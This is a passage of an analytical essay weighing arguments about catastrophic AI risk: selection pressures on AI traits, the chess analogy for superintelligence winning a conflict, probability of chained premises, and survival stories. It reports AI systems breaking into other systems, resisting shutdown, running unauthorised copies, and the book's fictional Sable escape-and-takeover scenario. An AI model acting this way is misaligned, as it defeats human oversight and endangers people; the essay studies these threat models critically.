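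Boudry and Friederich are right that Lewontin's three conditions do not make selfish AI inevitable. But their own forecast holds only if people keep control of reproduction, recognise harmful traits and have good reasons to select against them.

### What would settle it

| What to observe | Signs that people are losing control | Signs that domestication is working |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful traits that developers try to remove | They persist or become harder to detect | They become rarer, even in tests that developers did not prepare for |
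| Companies with stricter safeguards | They lose customers and computing power to less careful rivals | They keep up with their rivals or overtake them |
| Copies running without permission | They obtain their own computing power and keep spreading | People find them and shut them down |
| AI-designed successors | People approve designs they do not understand | People check the designs and reject some |

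Researchers could use the Price equation for a more direct test. They could measure a trait, such as resistance to being switched off, in many models and check whether models with more of it gain more users or have more influence on later models. This would show whether competition is spreading the trait, and comparing each model with its successor would show whether developers are removing it.

The events of summer 2026 fit both views. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in resembled a breeder's decision not to breed from an aggressive animal, but its rivals carried on. If OpenAI's later models stop breaking into other systems and the company keeps its place in the market, that will support Boudry and Friederich. If the models only make their break-ins less visible, or if OpenAI loses ground to companies that took fewer precautions, that will support Hendrycks.

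Good behaviour in everyday use would be weak evidence for either side, since a system that evolved to seem obedient would also behave well. Tests would reveal more if the system had something to gain from misbehaving and no sign that anyone was watching.

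## The claim that superintelligent AI would predictably win a conflict

Competition between AI systems could gradually take control away from people without a battle. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a superintelligence would also win an open conflict with humanity, and that people can know this without knowing how it would win. The usual comparison is with chess. An amateur who plays Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, can't predict its moves but can be almost certain of losing.

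### Kasparov and the drive to the airport

In his 2008 essay *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky asked what he was predicting when he said that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, was a better chess player than a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky wasn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their moves. If he had to guess the next move, he would pick the best one he could find, whoever was playing. But he expected the game to end in one of the vast number of positions in which Kasparov has won.

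In his other example, a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. He would make the same prediction if the friend lived in another part of the city and took a different route.

A reader of *[SEQ RERUN] Belief in Intelligence*, a later repost, objected that the total of many fair coin tosses is also predictable, though no coin is intelligent. That is true, but the total follows from the odds on each toss. A passenger who guessed the odds of each turn separately would expect to end up almost anywhere. To predict arriving at the airport, the passenger has to know that the driver chooses every turn to get there and will find another way if a road is closed.

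A thermostat set to 20 °C works similarly, without any intelligence. Nobody can say in advance when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. But the temperature is predictable because the thermostat keeps correcting it.

According to Yudkowsky, such a forecast requires the passenger to know that the friend wants to get to the airport, can plan a route and knows the city well enough. In the chess example, Yudkowsky knew Kasparov's goal and the rules of the game.

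### The easy call

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* applies this idea to the future of AI. In passages that Zvi quotes in his review, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is hard to predict when something will be invented, and they don't claim to know whether people have even ten years left. They consider it relatively easy to predict that if the laws of physics allow something, somebody will eventually do it. They think it can also be easy to predict what would happen to everyone if someone built a superintelligence soon.

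They divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome, and expect a superintelligence to excel at both wherever humans leave substantial room for improvement. Noughts and crosses leaves little room, since most adults can already force a draw.

The book also tells a story in which an AI called Sable escapes and takes over. Sable tries many tactics at each stage, and the authors stress that it doesn't matter which of them work. Zvi picks out three steps that a critic could challenge: all the copies of Sable work together, Sable gains a large lead over other AI systems, and nobody discovers it in time to organise a response. He largely accepts the book's conclusion but would add the word "probably".

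The argument has four premises:

1. Someone builds a superintelligence.
2. Its aims conflict with humanity's.
3. This difference in aims leads to an actual conflict.
4. The superintelligence has a decisive advantage in that conflict.

The book's title assumes the first premise, so the easy call concerns the other three. To support the second premise, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards an AI's behaviour but doesn't determine the aims behind it. Similarly, evolution favoured people who had many children, but it produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. To support the third, they argue that people take up resources and might switch the AI off or build a rival, so an AI could achieve almost any aim more easily without them.

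Yudkowsky does not expect anyone to solve the problem of giving AI the right aims. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that Yudkowsky called this failure "obvious" in a post on April Fool's Day 2022. The post announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares now leads, would adopt a "death with dignity" strategy. Kraus thinks the post only appeared to be a joke.

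### Are endpoints easier to predict than paths?

In a 2024 discussion on the LessWrong forum, Matthew Barnett complained that MIRI's researchers rarely say what will happen before the disaster they predict, so nobody can test their theory. He had the impression that several of them put the chance of doom this century above 80 per cent unless there is a global pause, while he put it below 20 per cent. Yudkowsky answered such complaints by saying that endpoints are easier to predict than the points along the way. Barnett thought this reversed the usual pattern in forecasting without a good reason.

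Other participants offered examples. Scientists can project the climate of 2100 but not the weather two months from now. Barnett replied that this compares an average with a single event, and that the climate of 2040 is easier to predict than the climate of 2100. Someone then brought up the Atlantic circulation. If it will almost certainly collapse by 2095, and is equally likely to collapse before or after 2050, a forecaster can be nearly sure about its state in 2100 but not in 2040. The dates come from a disputed estimate, but the reasoning is sound and applies to any irreversible change, such as the decay of a radioactive atom. Chemists can often predict the stable products of a reaction even when they can hardly observe the short-lived substances that form along the way.

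Barnett accepted that such cases exist. With chemical reactions, he said, both theory and experiment give strong reasons to expect an equilibrium. He had seen no comparable argument that the world would settle into one particular state after advanced AI arrived, however people developed it. Even if it did, someone would still have to show that everyone is dead in that state.

This objection is strong because extinction might not be the only permanent outcome. Reliable AI systems, for example, might permanently prevent anyone from building dangerous ones. Similarly, a pinball player whose table has two drains will certainly lose the ball eventually, but can't predict from that which drain it will go down.

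When another participant raised the example of Stockfish, Barnett said the comparison was too vague to assess, and asked several questions about it:

- Why would people and AI be playing a zero-sum game, in which one side can gain only what the other loses?
- Why would there be two sides, with all the humans on one and all the AI systems on the other?
- Does the AI want to win, or to pursue any goal at all?
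- Does winning mean getting more resources than people have, or killing everyone?

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about the last question. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) treats it as easy to predict that people will lose control of superhuman AI by default. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne) says humanity fails to survive if it dies out, nearly dies out or can no longer make meaningful choices. That definition doesn't include a world that AI governs but where people keep a good deal of freedom in their own lives. A reader could therefore expect people to lose control and still reject the claim in the book's title.

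One participant argued that someone who really knows an endpoint usually knows something about the path to it. An astronomer who knows that an asteroid will hit the Earth can say where it will appear in the sky next month, though perhaps not its colour. People who predicted early in 2020 that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an estimate of infections after two months. A theory of superintelligence should likewise predict something about the next few years, though it need not predict everything.

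Another participant replied with the example of flight. About four centuries before anyone built a working aeroplane, Leonardo da Vinci inferred from birds that people could fly, though his designs gave little indication of how they would do it. This is a fair example of predicting an outcome without knowing how it will come about, but it supports only claims about what is possible. Barnett did not dispute that superintelligence is possible and could be dangerous, but he objected to the high probability assigned to doom.

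A prediction about the path helps settle the dispute only if the two sides disagree about it. One participant expected a fairly safe AI that could do a lot of office work to arrive before a deadly one. Many optimists would also expect such a system, so its arrival would not show who was right. A more informative test would be whether AI systems become easier or harder to correct as they become more capable.

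Some participants thought the pessimists had already made one such mistake. MIRI's older illustrations featured genies that cause disasters by granting wishes too literally, whereas chatbots usually understand what people mean. Another participant answered that chatbots are evidence against a forecast about superintelligence only if superintelligence will resemble them. That defence is reasonable, but anyone who uses it can't also cite the misbehaviour of today's chatbots as evidence for the forecast.

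### What chess can and cannot support

Chess ratings give the certainty of the result a number. If a player's rating is D points below the opponent's, then

expected score per game = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. According to titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, Magnus Carlsen has a rating of 2853, and Stockfish 14 has an estimated 3549. The gap of 696 points means that Carlsen, the best human player, could expect about 1.8 points from 100 games. titotal, an amateur, has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of beating Carlsen by the same method, but adds that the real odds would depend more on whether Carlsen was drunk.

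Stockfish can win without playing perfectly. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* discusses its trouble with fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can't win but can keep the stronger side out forever. Computers also fail to solve some very long chess puzzles that people can solve. These weaknesses hardly ever save a human opponent in an ordinary game.

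Chess therefore supports part of the fourth premise. A large advantage in skill can decide a contest even if the stronger side makes mistakes and nobody can predict its moves. But people know this about Stockfish from an enormous number of games, and they have no such record for a conflict with a superintelligence.

The chess comparison doesn't support the other three premises, because the rules of chess already assume that the opponent exists, wants the opposite result and has agreed to play. Two chess players can't both win, but people and AI might trade, ignore each other or form alliances that include both people and AIs.

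Chess players also start with the same pieces. A player with only a king can never checkmate an opponent who has a full set, however well they play. titotal played games in which Stockfish started without some of its pieces, to see how much extra material a weak player needs to beat it. At the start of a real conflict, people would probably control nearly all the resources, including the power stations, factories and weapons. But the AI might be able to wait and gain resources before anyone knew that a conflict had begun. Zvi expects people to hand over control voluntarily, with almost no safeguards. The conquest of Mexico shows that a small force can win by gaining allies, though many similar expeditions failed.

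*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws the opposite lesson from chess, that superintelligence is not omnipotence. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from scratch in less than 24 hours and decisively beat Stockfish, but it still had to follow the rules of the game, just as a superintelligence would have to obey the laws of physics. The essay argues that the physics of producing energy is so well understood that people have probably at least considered any energy technology a superintelligence would build. This limits how surprising its technology could be, but it doesn't show that people could match it, since an army can understand its enemy's aircraft and have none of its own.

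The two cases differ most in what people know about the opponent's goal. Yudkowsky could predict Kasparov's result because he knew that Kasparov wanted to checkmate his opponent. But Yudkowsky and Soares say that the preferences of an advanced AI would be "practically impossible to predict".

Suppose someone gets into a stranger's car, knowing only that the driver is excellent. The passenger can't predict where the car will end up. But if there are many possible destinations and the driver doesn't care what the passenger wants, the car probably won't end up at the passenger's hotel. The passenger can also predict that the driver will stop for fuel if the journey is long.

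The prediction about fuel corresponds to an argument by Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro, which Cappelen and colleagues use, that a sufficiently intelligent system would seek power and resources because they help with almost any goal. This argument fills the gap better than chess can, because it doesn't require knowing the AI's final goal. But it doesn't show how much power a system would seek or what risks it would take to get it. The prediction about the hotel is weaker still, because AI companies are trying, with uncertain success, to build systems that do what people ask, rather than choosing goals at random.

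### Four premises at 90 per cent

A person can be confident of every premise and much less confident of the conclusion. If each of the four has a 90 per cent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all four are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The table shows how quickly the total falls. The last column assumes that someone does build a superintelligence, as the book's title does.

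| Confidence in each premise | All four true | Other three true if someone builds it |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 97% |
| 95% | 81% | 86% |
| 90% | 66% | 73% |
| 80% | 41% | 51% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% |
| 40% | 3% | 6% |

To be 95 per cent sure of the conclusion, a forecaster would need almost 99 per cent confidence in each of the four premises. Moderate disagreements about the premises become large ones about the conclusion. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed the book critically, put the chance of extinction from misaligned AI at 2.6 per cent, according to *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*. Four premises at 40 per cent each would give the same figure. Someone with 90 per cent confidence in each premise, a little more than double, would reach about 66 per cent, which is roughly 25 times higher. Bentham's Bulldog still finds the risk appalling, and thinks a misaligned superintelligence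 is much more likely than a car accident to kill a given person.

Multiplying the premises' probabilities can also make the total too low, because people often judge each premise by itself and forget to assume that the earlier ones are true. The chance that some future AI will fight humanity may seem small, but it is surely higher if the AI is far cleverer than people, wants something incompatible with their survival and knows that they may switch it off.

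The conclusion could be true even if one of the premises is false. If disaster has a 66 per cent chance of happening by the main route, and a 20 per cent chance of happening by some other route when the main one fails, the total chance is 0.66 + 0.34 × 0.2, or about 73 per cent.

### Several routes to the same result

MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) uses this reasoning for the fourth premise. It argues that an AI able to do science and engineering at a human level could quickly outperform people, and that any one of several advantages would be enough. Engineers can design the AI specifically for such work, which the human brain did not evolve to do. It can run faster on more hardware. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train one could probably run a great many copies.

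If there were five such advantages, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of being enough, the chance that at least one would be enough is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 per cent. But the advantages share some weaknesses. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that people keep firm control of the factories and power supply, which would make all five useless. The chance that at least one is enough then falls to 0.8 × 0.92, or about 74 per cent, and, as with the bent coins, adding more advantages could never raise it above 80 per cent.

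Soares reverses the calculation because he thinks that disaster is the default and that people have to get many things right to avoid it, including the technical work and international coordination. In 2022 he estimated a more than 90 per cent chance of ruin within the lifetimes of people then alive. If survival required four successes, each with an even chance, multiplying those chances would give only 6 per cent. He admits that the successes are not independent. A world competent enough to solve one problem is more likely to solve the others, so the chance of survival must be higher than this product.

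### Four survival stories

Cappelen and colleagues also start from survival, but they look for ways in which a single success would be enough. They describe four:

- In a technical plateau, scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. Their main doubt is that more computing power has kept bringing progress. Even without superintelligence, millions of human-level systems in charge of weapons and much of the economy might be dangerous enough.
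- In a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. The ban would have to last for thousands of years, although every company and country would be tempted to break it.
- Alignment means that powerful AI systems have goals that don't lead them to destroy humanity. They need not be kind, only indifferent. But if an indifferent AI flew off into space, companies would simply build another that was more useful to them.
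- Oversight means that people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Over such long periods, even rare failures add up. A risk of one in a thousand each year gives a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in a thousand years.

The researchers treat these as four layers of protection, only one of which has to hold. They multiply the chances that each layer fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. *What are the odds?* (2025) examines this method and notes that it doesn't matter whether the stories overlap, because the probability that two events both happen is always the probability of one times the probability of the other given the first.

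The table gives five of their illustrations. Except in the last column, each percentage is the chance that a layer holds if the earlier layers fail.

| Person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
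| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

Cappelen and colleagues also consider a hesitant pessimist who gives each of the four layers a 5 to 25 per cent chance of preventing destruction, which makes the probability of destruction between 32 and 81 per cent. (They give the lower figure as 24 per cent, but 0.75⁴ is 0.32.) They conclude that the risk is probably at least 5 per cent, because a much lower figure requires great confidence in particular survival stories.

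The pessimist's 66 per cent equals the combined probability of four premises at 90 per cent each, and the two calculations are closely related. The first premise of the chess argument is true only if both plateaus fail, the second only if alignment fails, and the fourth only if oversight fails. Listing survival stories therefore doesn't raise the probability of disaster, but it does mean that optimists have to say which layer they are relying on, just as pessimists have to defend each of the four premises.

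Both totals depend on how many items are on the list. A fifth survival story with an even chance of success would halve every figure in the last column. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other stories but leave readers to add them.

The total does rise if some route to disaster avoids one of the layers. An AI that had no aim of harming anyone might still help a terrorist group cause harm, and competition might take power away from people without any AI starting a conflict. These routes increase the danger, but not the chance that a superintelligence would win a conflict.

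Measures against one route can also make another more likely. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) notes that restricting the most advanced models to governments and trusted companies might keep them away from terrorists but concentrate power in a few hands. Cappelen and colleagues also imagine a case where one layer of protection weakens another. A safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They want safety researchers to prepare to use any accident to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

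### Does chaos protect people?

Some writers use unpredictability to argue against the fourth premise. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, describes a story that people sometimes tell about superintelligence. In the story, an AI locked in a box says something that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation. This sets off a chain of events that no human could follow, ending with factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts calls this ridiculous because no intelligence could predict such a chain through all the chaotic systems involved.

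The group compares conflict to three games. Children can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no AI can do better. People turned out to play chess far below the best possible level. In pinball, nobody can plan beyond a few bounces, so an AI would have to win by reacting faster or avoiding the chaotic parts of the table. People would be at a serious disadvantage only if the skills that decide a conflict are more like those of chess than those of the other two games.

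AI Impacts reports that chaos among neurons typically makes their exact behaviour unpredictable in less than a second. An AI therefore could not manipulate someone by testing thousands of sentences on an exact copy of their brain. It would have to rely on general rules about what persuades people, as advertisers and swindlers do. AI Impacts thinks the limit on persuasion might be fairly low, but says it hasn't yet checked this against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved.

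The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argue that intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones, so people with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion. Chief executives may need charisma as well as intelligence, and companies may accept a little less intelligence to get more charisma. Even in a chaotic system, greater intelligence should help with the hard task of finding good rules of thumb.

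A more basic reply is that one can control a chaotic system without predicting it far ahead. Suppose a player knows a pinball's position to within a tenth of a millimetre, and each bounce multiplies the error by five. After four bounces the error is more than 6 cm, and the prediction is useless. But if the player could measure the ball after every bounce and nudge it back to within a tenth of a millimetre of its course, the error would never exceed half a millimetre. A double pendulum also swings chaotically when left alone, but engineers can keep it upright by vibrating its support rapidly.

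Control of this kind requires continual contact. AI Impacts notes that anyone trying to control the weather would have to adjust their methods every day as new uncertainties grew. If an AI lost access to the people or machines it was steering, its influence would soon become unpredictable. Its opponents could also make their own corrections, or base some decisions on random numbers that the AI could not foresee. Chaos therefore makes it implausible that an AI could win a conflict with one perfectly chosen sentence, but it is much less of an obstacle to an AI that can watch what happens and act again.

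If the argument from chaos set a general limit on success, it would also apply to human plans. People face the same unpredictable weather, markets and brains, yet they have landed on the Moon and eradicated smallpox by finding the parts of the world they could predict and correcting their mistakes as they went. Chaos would protect humanity from a superintelligence only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting. Nobody has shown this, and anyone who expects science to keep advancing must believe that many remain.
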